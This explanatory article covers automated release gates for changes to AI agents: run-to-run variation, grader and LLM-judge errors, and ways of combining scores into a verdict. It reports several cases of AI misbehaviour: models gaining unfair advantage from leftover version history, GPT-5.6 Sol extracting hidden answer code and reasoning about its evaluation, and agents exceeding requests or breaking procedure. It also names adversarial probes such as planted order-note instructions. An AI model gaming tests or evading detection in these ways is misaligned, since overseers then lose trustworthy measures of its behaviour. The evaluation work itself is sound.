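# Automated ship or no-ship gates for changes to AI agents, and the limits of single scores

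## What does a verdict gate decide?

A verdict gate is an automated rule that turns a changed AI agent's test results into one of three verdicts: ship, hold or block. A change marked "ship" goes out to users, one marked "hold" waits until someone has gathered more evidence or reviewed it, and one marked "block" is not released. Teams build these gates into their release software because they edit their agents often and cannot reread hundreds of test conversations after every edit.

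An AI agent here is a language model together with its instructions, its tools and the program that runs it, able to take actions in several steps. The program passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results to the model until the task ends. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on replaying failed agent runs, gives issuing refunds, submitting trades and deleting files as examples of these actions. An agent change is an edit to any part of the agent. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing which tests to rerun after a change, lists these parts as the underlying model, the prompts, the text-generation settings, the supporting code and the external tools. The candidate is the version a developer wants to ship, and the baseline is the version now in use.

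Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, defines the basic terms of testing. A test case is one task with fixed inputs and a success criterion. A grader scores some aspect of what the agent did. It may be ordinary code, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's work. Graders can look at the transcript, which is the full record of the run, or at the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. The two can differ, as when an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. A threshold is the value a result must reach for its check to pass, and the verdict is what the gate returns after all the checks finish.

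### From gated commits to agents

Ordinary software has had gates for a long time. In a gated commit, a server merges a developer's change with the latest shared version of the code, builds the program and runs the tests, and it accepts the change only if everything passes. Deployment pipelines extended the idea to releases, so that a new version can be released only after it passes a series of checks. Jez Humble and David Farley's book *Continuous Delivery* popularised this approach in 2010. Requiring every test to pass works because one failing test of ordinary code reliably indicates a fault.

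A failed test is harder to interpret in machine learning, because a trained model always gets some cases wrong, and a new version can raise overall accuracy while failing cases that the old one got right. Muse and colleagues explain that a single failure is therefore weak evidence of a regression (something the baseline did acceptably and the candidate does worse), while the score over the whole test suite is too coarse to show a developer what broke. Following earlier work on testing language models, they divide the suite into slices of related cases and fail the new version if any slice falls below a threshold, such as the previous version's score on that slice. Verdict gates for agents combine the pipeline's power to stop a release with model validation's practice of reading results as rates.

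### Why one line can change anything

The effects of editing a system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, are harder to trace than those of editing a function. A programmer can usually find which other parts of the program call a function. But the model processes every instruction in the prompt along with the user's request at every step, so a sentence about tone can affect which tool the agent calls.

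Muse and colleagues measured a case of this with mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent. Its developers had revised mainly the instructions for handing in finished work: the new text broadened the condition for submitting, renamed the submission command and ruled out further editing afterwards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the share that the agent resolved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. The edit concerned the last step of the job, yet 28 of the 52 slices got worse. (They counted any increase in a slice's failures, however small, so some of the 28 may be trivial.)

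Rewording a prompt can change an agent's behavior even when the meaning stays the same. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents left to direct themselves in public service scenarios, included a pilot of 80 runs with paraphrased prompts. In one scenario, a small model wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one paraphrase, and in all under another. These percentages are rough because each condition had only ten runs, and each model's general type of outcome stayed the same under every rewording. The rewordings changed how often particular behaviors occurred, which is also what a gate measures.

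A team therefore has to rerun the whole suite, or a well-chosen part of it, after edits that look harmless, and the tests can still miss a regression. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. After weeks of tests without a regression, Anthropic added one instruction about reply length to its coding agent, Claude Code. It withdrew the instruction four days later, when a broader evaluation showed a 3% drop.

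### Why identical runs differ

An agent given the same test case twice may pass once and fail once, partly because its output is random by design. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token.

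A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server, affects the order of addition. The same request can therefore get slightly different numbers from one minute to the next. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that choice. The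 laboratory made all 1,000 texts identical by fixing the order of addition, but this slowed processing, and a separate test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Agents add more variation. Their tools read outside data that may have changed since the last run, and *Chronicle* points out that retries change how many times a step runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in overall score, depending on the agent and its settings, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and ended in different strategies. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared 432 combinations of task and configuration, with five runs each.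 Even among genuine attempts, it attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. The 5.8-point drop after the mini-swe-agent edit is near the top of the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found for unchanged agents, so chance may account for part of it.

### One change, from proposal to release

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example. A shop runs a support agent that answers questions and can issue refunds. A developer adds one line to its instructions, telling it to settle the customer's request in the first reply whenever it can. When she submits the edit, the pipeline builds a candidate with the same model, tools and program as the baseline, plus the new line.

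The pipeline then runs the candidate on every test case, starting each time from a clean copy of the customer database, because leftovers from earlier runs can distort the results. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the version history left by earlier attempts. Graders then score each run. For a refund case, Anthropic's guide suggests using code to check that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within $100 and left a processed refund in the records, and an LLM judge to assess whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

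Next the gate applies its rule to the scores. If the verdict is "ship", the pipeline installs the candidate, perhaps for a small share of users at first (a staged rollout). The team then keeps watching how it behaves with real users. If the verdict is "block", the baseline stays in place and the developer gets the list of failed cases. If the verdict is "hold", the decision goes to a person or the pipeline does more runs.

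Changes other than the team's own edits can also trigger a gate. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a frozen set of high-value cases whenever the provider changes the model, the team changes the prompts, or the underlying document collection has a major update. The results are compared with a baseline to find new factual errors, weakened refusals, leaks of sensitive data and worse bias measurements, but the wording need not be identical. In regulated settings, the organisation also uses the results to document why it accepted an update or rolled it back.

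### Gates, reports and code that agents write

A check is a gate only if the release process acts on its result, whatever the feature is called. A dashboard can show the same numbers as a gate without affecting the release. Letta's *Gates*, the documentation of an agent platform, describes a simple gate. When the evaluation program ends, it returns an exit code, a number that other programs can read. Code 0 lets deployment continue and code 1 blocks it. The full results are kept either way, so adding a gate to a report loses no information. Mistral's *Set goals* describes a feature that prints PASS or FAIL beside each score in the terminal. A printed FAIL stops a release only if a person or another program acts on it. Letta's exit code also depends on the pipeline, which a team can configure to ignore failures.

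A verdict gate for an agent change judges how the agent will behave in tasks it has yet to perform. When a coding agent writes software, the gate on its commits uses the same machinery but judges a piece of code. Regressions are common in agent-written code too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models long chains of programming requests and found that breaking existing behaviour made up 37 to 55% of each model's first failures, according to labels that a language model assigned. A conventional test suite can catch much of that, and the code will usually keep behaving as it did in the test, but passing a test doesn't give the same assurance about an agent's later behaviour.

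### A current example

In July 2026, the agent framework Mastra added features called gates and verdicts. *Introducing Gates and Verdicts for Mastra Evals* (Scanlon, 2026) demonstrates them on a weather agent. Checks with a definite answer, such as whether the agent called the weather tool without an error, score 0 or 1 and serve as gates. Scorers rate matters of degree, such as completeness and tone, and Mastra compares each scorer's average over all test items with a threshold. In the example, completeness averages 0.85 against a threshold of 0.7, and tone averages 0.97 against a threshold of 0.5.

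Mastra's *Gates and verdicts* gives the exact rule:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| failed | at least one gate averages below 1.0 over the test items |
| scored | every gate averages 1.0, but at least one average misses its threshold |
| passed | every gate averages 1.0 and every threshold is met |

Each gate is thus a hard requirement, so one bad item out of hundreds blocks the change whatever the other results are. The thresholds are far more forgiving because they are fixed numbers applied to averages. A completeness score that fell from 0.85 to 0.71 between versions would still count as passed. In Mastra's sample code for a pipeline, "failed" ends the process with exit code 1, while "scored" only prints a warning. Scanlon's announcement contains one test that accepts anything except "failed" and another that requires "passed", so "scored" can mean ship or block depending on how the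 developer writes the test. Six weeks later, Scanlon (2026) extended the same checks to whole conversations in *Introducing Multi-turn Evals for Mastra Agents*.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can err by passing a harmful change, called a missed regression, or by stopping an acceptable one, called a false block. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, both errors can happen even when every test case is sound. For example, a team might accept an agent that handles each of 30 critical cases correctly 99% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance of a perfect score on all 30 is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so a gate that requires a perfect score would stop this agent roughly one time in four. Loosening the requirement would let more bad versions through, so the right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each one does.

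Deciding whether to ship a change to the shop's support agent can be awkward. The agent's test suite has 200 cases: routine questions, valid refund requests it should grant, and refund requests it must refuse. The pipeline runs each version once on every case.

| Test cases | Number | Baseline passes | Candidate passes | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine questions | 120 | 108 (90.0%) | 116 (96.7%) | +8 |
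| Valid refunds | 50 | 40 (80.0%) | 43 (86.0%) | +3 |
| Refunds it must refuse | 30 | 29 (96.7%) | 24 (80.0%) | −5 |
| All cases | 200 | 177 (88.5%) | 183 (91.5%) | +6 |

The overall pass rate is a scalar score, one number that summarises many results, and it rises by three points. In the bottom group, where a failure means paying out money against the shop's policy, failures rise from one to six. If the extra failures reflect a real change in the agent's behaviour, shipping the candidate would expose customers to a regression. If they are due to chance in a single run, blocking it could discard a real improvement, though the eleven gains in the other two groups come from the same run and could also be due to chance.

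## How far can the scores that enter a gate be trusted?

The results for the shop's support agent came from graders, and graders make mistakes. A gate only compares a score with a threshold, so a grading error can make the verdict wrong. The size and direction of the error depend on the kind of evidence.

### Checks on the final state

A check written in code, such as the one that looks for a processed refund in the shop's records, gives the same answer every time it reads the same state. It confirms that the specified result exists, and it gives the wrong answer when its author specified the wrong result or left out part of the right one.

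*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used public test suites for agents and found seven in which a passing grade did not reliably mean success. One was τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts the task as a success if the database stays unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

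The shop's suite has the same weakness if its 30 refusal cases check only that no refund went out. An agent that never answered anyone would pass all 30, or 15% of the suite. A team can find this problem by running a do-nothing agent through its tests, and can fix it by also requiring the agent to look up the order and tell the customer why it refused.

Other checks in the study were too weak or too brittle. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers in those inputs, not their shapes or memory layouts, which overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks use real websites. Changes to those websites after its release broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points. A gate that compared a new run with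 a score stored before the websites changed would have reported a regression even if the agent had not changed.

Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the test environment and checking things that the agent had no reason to alter, to catch, for example, an agent that issues a correct refund but also deletes a customer record. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses their checklist, with a separate agent computing the scores on data that the tested agent could not reach.

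### Tests that reject good work

Software tests are final-state checks too. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that programmers had already fixed in public, and its tests come from their fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. The company's o3 model had not consistently solved any of these 138 tasks over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one task is to add a feature to a diagram tool, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution fails if it uses a different function name. Another 18.8% had tests for features outside the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

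The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones that a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 are flawed. Three experts had reviewed each task in 2024 to remove this kind of fault. OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it tested could recall details of some tasks or their solutions from training, so a pass was not always a sign of skill.

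OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and panels of five engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Both checked only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed. An independent audit of the full set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

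The best models scored 80.3%. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 70%, so some of the broken tasks must be passable. The auditors found tests that accept incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Some of these faults harm a gate more than others. A task that no version can pass lowers the baseline and candidate scores equally, so the two can still be compared. An overly strict test can make a candidate look worse when it has only switched from one valid solution to another, and a weak test can hide a real regression.

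### Checks on the path

An agent can reach the right result while breaking procedure, for example by paying a valid refund without verifying who asked for it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found breaches of procedure in 27 to 78% of the successes credited to agents. A path check can use the log of tool calls to establish which calls the agent made, in what order and with what inputs. It gives the wrong result when an agent takes an acceptable path that the check's author did not foresee, such as relying on a customer's existing login.

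Path checks and LLM judges can agree barely more often than chance about the same log. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a formal check of whether the tool results support an agent's answer with an LLM judge that read the same log. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 logs. But the check accepted only 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%, and because both rejected most answers, they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.09.

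*AgentLTL* interprets the judge as a stricter version of the check, but the agreement rate does not support this. If the judge had accepted only answers that also passed the check, the two would have agreed on 85.5% of the logs. They agreed on fewer, so each must have accepted some answers that the other rejected. The comparison alone does not show which was right in those cases.

### LLM judges

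LLM judges can grade qualities that code cannot, such as clarity, but their accuracy varies greatly from task to task. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to questions about statutes, was too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers people accepted, and accepted only 3% of those people rejected. The judge in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a policy chatbot for students, was too lenient. Its correctness scores averaged 1.44 out of 2, while people's averaged 1.24, and its agreement with people had a kappa of only 0.14. Judges in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) did much better, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, when they had notes listing the subgoals a run should achieve.

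A team therefore needs to test a judge on the team's own cases before using it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows one way to do this. Two people labelled 60 items, split into a development set and a held-out set. On both sets, a judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15% of its accusations of lying. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified. Each judge also graded everything three times to expose labels that changed between runs.

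Even an accurate judge doesn't help if its findings never reach the gate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering agent that their company had deployed for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the gate failed none, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the shopping cart or the step where a customer confirms an order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate used none of these scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

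The evidence comes from one agent at one small company, and the test conversations included more hard cases than real traffic would. The missing connection between the judge and the gate doesn't depend on the sample, though, because it is a fact about the software.

### How judge errors shrink a regression

Two numbers describe a judge that answers pass or fail. Sensitivity is the share of truly good runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad runs that it fails. The pass rate it reports combines good runs that it recognised with bad runs that it missed:

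observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. If 90% of the baseline's replies are good, the judge passes 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 87.5%, of them. If 82% of the candidate's replies are good, it passes 81.5%. The measured drop is six points when the true drop is eight, so a gate that blocks any drop of more than seven points lets the candidate through.

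The correction's denominator, here 0.75, is the factor by which the judge shrinks every difference. Statisticians call it Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, whose scores can't be corrected. The formula also fails when a grader passes everything, as the gate on the ordering agent did, because it then returns 100% or more whatever the true pass rate is. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that only independent human review can show how many defects such a gate has missed.

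A team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate θ is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

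where p is the observed rate over n runs, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad runs in the labelled set. With 200 graded runs and 100 labelled runs of each kind, the 95% interval around the baseline's 90% is about plus or minus eight points. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be under five. Grading an unlimited number of runs would still leave about five points, because the labelled set would not have grown.

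Lee and colleagues tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their 95% intervals covered the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials. But for all seven judges they examined there, using the same number of human labels to grade test cases directly would have given a more precise estimate than the corrected scores. On an easier benchmark, a judge's corrected scores were more precise than human grading alone.

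### When a change of style defeats the correction

The correction assumes that a judge's errors depend only on whether a run is good or bad. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and name length and style as other possible influences. A change to the agent can easily alter both. The shop's new instruction, to settle the request in the first reply, may well make the agent's wrong answers sound more complete and final. Suppose the judge now fails only 50% of bad replies, down from 80%, while its sensitivity stays at 95%.

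| Version | True pass rate | Judge reports | After correction with the old error rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 90.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Candidate, judge errs as before | 82.0% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| Candidate, judge misled by the new style | 82.0% | 86.9% | 89.2% |

In the last row an eight-point regression has shrunk to less than one point, and the correction has hardly helped.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that real data can be worse. It compares two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points below Qwen. The correction that assumes the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The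 correction made the result worse because dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the judge's errors on the two models.

Labelling answers from both versions makes it possible to account for differences in the judge's errors between them. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each version and the difference between the two. On biology questions, these figures gave a clear warning. On mathematics questions they looked acceptable, but the shared correction still turned a true 0.3-point lead for Gemma into an 8.9-point deficit. An estimator called PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled average for each model and refines it with judge scores, came much closer in mathematics. In biology it got the direction right, but its estimate of the gap, about 15 points, was too large.

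Two versions of one agent usually resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen, so the mismatch in a gate may be smaller. Confirming this requires labelling some of the candidate's runs by hand, and doing so for every edit brings back much of the human work that the judge was meant to save.

### Adversarial safety tests

In an adversarial test, the tester deliberately tries to make an agent fail. They might tell the shop's agent that a manager has approved a refund, or hide an instruction in an order note. A failure shows that the attack works, but an agent that passes could still fail on another attempt or against a different attack. Because testers choose hard cases, the overall failure rate is a poor guide to how often the agent fails in everyday use.

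These tests are more informative for comparing versions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the absolute rate was low. In the GPT-5.6 safety report, OpenAI also warns that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those at launch. This is also a reason to rerun a gate's baseline instead of reusing an old score.

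A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad behaviours, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a rise is of danger. But when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what one test of deliberate underperformance was measuring, it was entirely wrong in about 70% of those samples, according to the trade publication Forkast.

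### Human review

Every calibration of a judge treats human labels as the truth, but people miss things too. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations independently. They agreed on 90%, with a kappa of 0.61, but one flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect. Reviewers agree more when they have something to check against. *Beyond Case Law* reports a kappa of 0.88 between two of its authors, who had the official answer and the relevant legal texts beside each question.

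Human review can find faults that nobody thought to write a test for, but it is slow. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes runs with hundreds of steps, in which a reviewer has to decide what each step was for and whether it made progress. A team has time for that when calibrating a judge or reviewing disputed cases, but hardly for every edit to a prompt.

### Latency and cost

A program can measure response time and spending exactly, without judging quality, but people can misread the results. The ordering agent's conversations took a median of 73 seconds, but the slowest 5% took more than 192, and an average would hide those long waits. Response time also depends on how busy the servers are, so a candidate tested at a quiet hour can look faster than it is. The do-nothing agent from τ-bench would be very fast and very cheap, so a saving in time or money counts only alongside evidence that the agent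 still does its job.

### Scoring decisions inside a score

Sometimes everyone agrees on what an agent did and the score still depends on how to count it. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent program. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with such runs:

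| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

Counting the runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three values robust and relied partly on other benchmark results to judge the model's capability. A gate with a limit of, say, 24 hours would give opposite results for the same runs, depending on how someone had chosen to count them.

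Ordinary scores also depend on smaller choices of this kind. *When Agents Fail* (2026) lists several from current benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2 counts a correct result as a success even if the program around the agent exits abnormally afterwards. VitaBench gives credit only if a run meets every requirement, while other benchmarks award partial credit. Some reported scores are the best of four runs and others are the mean, so an agent that scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 on a task gets either 0.9 or 0.45.

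The shop also has to choose a scoring rule. Its candidate passed 43 of 50 valid refund cases. Suppose the payment service timed out in three of the seven failures. The pass rate is 86% if the timeouts count as failures, 91% (43 of 47) if they are excluded, and 92% if those three cases are rerun and all pass. A 90% threshold blocks the candidate under the first rule and passes it under the other two. The team should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results, apply it to both versions, and report the number of timeouts beside the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) calls for a fresh audit whenever the scoring rule, the grader or the test environment changes.

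## How does a gate turn several results into one verdict?

After grading, the shop's gate has three pass rates for the candidate: 96.7% on routine questions, 86.0% on valid refunds and 80.0% on refunds it must refuse. It needs a rule to turn them into one verdict. Common rules give opposite verdicts on these numbers because they differ in which results can make up for others.

### Weighted averages

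The simplest rule multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with one threshold. If the results q₁ to qₙ lie between 0 and 1 and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the gate ships the candidate when

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ ≥ t

Decision theorists call such a rule compensatory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that this means a strong result on one criterion can offset a weak result on another. The weights determine how large a gain on one criterion must be to offset a given loss on another.

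An overall pass rate is a weighted average too, even if nobody chose the weights. Pooling the shop's 200 cases gives routine questions 60% of the weight, valid refunds 25% and refusals 15%, only because the suite contains 120, 50 and 30 of them. One extra correct routine answer then offsets one wrongful refund, and the candidate beats the baseline by 91.5% to 88.5%. If each group gets a third of the weight, one wrongful refund cancels four correct routine answers, and the baseline wins by 88.9% to 87.6%. With a threshold of 88%, the gate ships the candidate under the pooled weights but blocks it under equal weights. The baseline overtakes the candidate once refusals carry about 28% of the weight.

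Giving refusals a larger weight helps, but a high average still doesn't guarantee good results on refusals. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average of two or more results can favor a system that is worse on the critical dimension. Suppose the critical dimension has weight w. System A scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − w. System B scores b on everything, so its average is b. A ranks higher whenever b is above 0 but below 1 − w. The paper concludes that a composite score may rank systems that have already qualified, but should not decide which ones qualify.

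The same arithmetic gives the worst critical result that can get past a threshold. If everything else is perfect, the candidate ships as long as its critical result is at least

1 − (1 − t)/w

With a threshold of 85% and the pooled weights, the lowest refusal score that can still pass is zero. An agent could pay out all 30 refunds that it should refuse and still ship if it handled everything else correctly. Equal weights raise the minimum refusal score to 55%. To guarantee 95% on refusals with equal weights, the shop would have to raise its threshold to 98.3%, and neither version scores close to that.

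*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates two assumptions behind any weighted sum. The first is that the results share a scale, so that five points on one test represent as much improvement as five points on another. The second is that a gain in one place may offset a failure elsewhere. In the paper's legal example, a high score on quantitative work doesn't compensate for a citation that doesn't lead to a source. The shop might accept a slightly worse tone for slightly more complete answers, but accepting more wrongful refunds in exchange for either is a policy decision, which a team can make without noticing when it sets the weights. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which discusses accuracy under the EU's AI Act, likewise treats the choice between one combined figure and separate requirements as partly a value judgment. Teams can't entirely avoid that judgment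 by reporting a standard metric, since popular ones such as F scores already combine finer measurements.

A check's weight also differs from its influence on the result. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indices, advises against treating nominal weights as measures of importance. If every version scores 97% on a check, that check can carry half the total weight without affecting which version scores highest overall.

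Missing results can also inflate a combined score. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a system that scores applications built on language models by taking a weighted average of measures such as task success, policy compliance, cost and response time. If a measure is missing, the formula drops it and divides by the sum of the remaining weights. That makes sense when a measure doesn't apply to a task, and the system does report which measures are missing. But if the shop's refusal tests crashed, the same formula with pooled weights would raise the candidate's score from 91.5% to 93.5%.

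### Requiring every check to pass

The strictest simple rule gives each result its own threshold and ships the candidate only if

q₁ ≥ t₁ and q₂ ≥ t₂ and … and qₙ ≥ tₙ

When a gate sets a minimum for each result, a high result can't make up for a low one. Suppose the shop sets minimums of 85% for routine questions, 75% for valid refunds and 95% for refusals. The baseline meets all three. The candidate beats the minimums for routine questions and valid refunds by more than ten points each, but it handles only 24 refusal cases correctly and needs 29, so the gate blocks it.

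The rule also produces odd verdicts. It stops a version whose only errors are two wrongful refunds (93.3% on refusals). It ships a version with 102 correct routine answers, 38 correct refunds and 29 correct refusals, even though it is worse than the baseline in two groups and better in none. Each extra check also makes random variation more likely to stop a good candidate.

The rule stops a strong result on one check from offsetting a weak result on another, but the pass rate within each group is still an average. A $5 refund paid one day after the deadline and a $100 refund paid to an impostor therefore each count as one failure in 30.

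*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes an index that combines behaviour, context quality, compliance evidence and governance control. The index limits how far these can offset one another and blocks a release when a mandatory control fails. A common way to limit offsetting is the geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. For the shop, it gives 88.6% for the baseline and 87.3% for the candidate, almost the same as the plain average with equal weights. The geometric mean heavily penalizes results near zero but only slightly penalizes a result of 80%, even when that result means paying one improper claim in five.

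### Hard requirements before the average

A gate can also treat a few checks as hard requirements and average the rest. It ships the candidate if

qᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every hard requirement i, and the weighted average of the other results ≥ t

If the shop's only hard requirement is 95% on refusals, the gate blocks the candidate even though it scores 93.5% on the other 170 cases, compared with 87.1% for the baseline. Within those 170 cases, high scores on one type of case can still offset low scores on another. If the gate requires only an 85% average across them, a version that answered every routine question correctly could ship even if it turned down half of the valid refunds. If the shop wants to protect customers who are owed money, it also needs a minimum score for valid refunds.

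Spinnaker, an open-source tool for releasing software, applies a rule of this type to canary releases, staged rollouts in which the new version runs beside the old one. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, a statistical test checks whether each metric, such as response time, passes or has moved too far. The score of a group of metrics is the percentage that passed, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. If a metric marked as critical fails by more than its limit, the overall score becomes 0. For other metrics, the scores count only passes and failures, so a 30% slowdown and a 300% slowdown can lower the overall score by the same amount. A metric without data normally drops out of the average, but a team can choose to count it as a failure, and the whole release fails if half or more of the metrics have no data.

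Maiorano's readiness harness adds policy compliance as a hard requirement on top of its weighted score. Maiorano tested it with two harmful prompt changes on two collections of support tickets, and the gate rejected all four combinations. In one, the changed prompt raised routing accuracy by seven points and task success by three, and replies came faster, but policy compliance fell by eight points. A gate that measured only success and speed would have passed it. On the other collection, the same type of change failed with drops of one to three points on each measure, or only one or two tickets out of 60. The experiment included no harmless edits, so it doesn't show how often a gate this sensitive would block one.

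*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on choosing AI models for a given robot, states when it is safer to check requirements before comparing scores. Suppose every model that fails a requirement carries a risk of at least R_fail, the best qualifying model carries R_best, and mistakes in ranking add at most ε. If the top-scoring model fails a requirement, checking first is safer when

R_fail > R_best + ε

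Checking fitness first makes sense only if running an unfit model is worse than picking a slightly inferior one among the fit. If all the models qualify, checking first changes nothing. The shop could reasonably accept that condition for an agent that pays one improper claim in five. It is harder to accept for a version that refuses 28 of 30 improper claims when the minimum is 29, so the case for a hard requirement is weakest just below its threshold.

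### Priority order

A gate with a priority order compares the two versions on the most important criterion first, and moves to the next criterion only if they tie. A tie means that the results differ by no more than a chosen margin. The candidate ships if it is better on the first criterion where the difference exceeds the margin. (If they tie on everything, the team needs a separate rule.)

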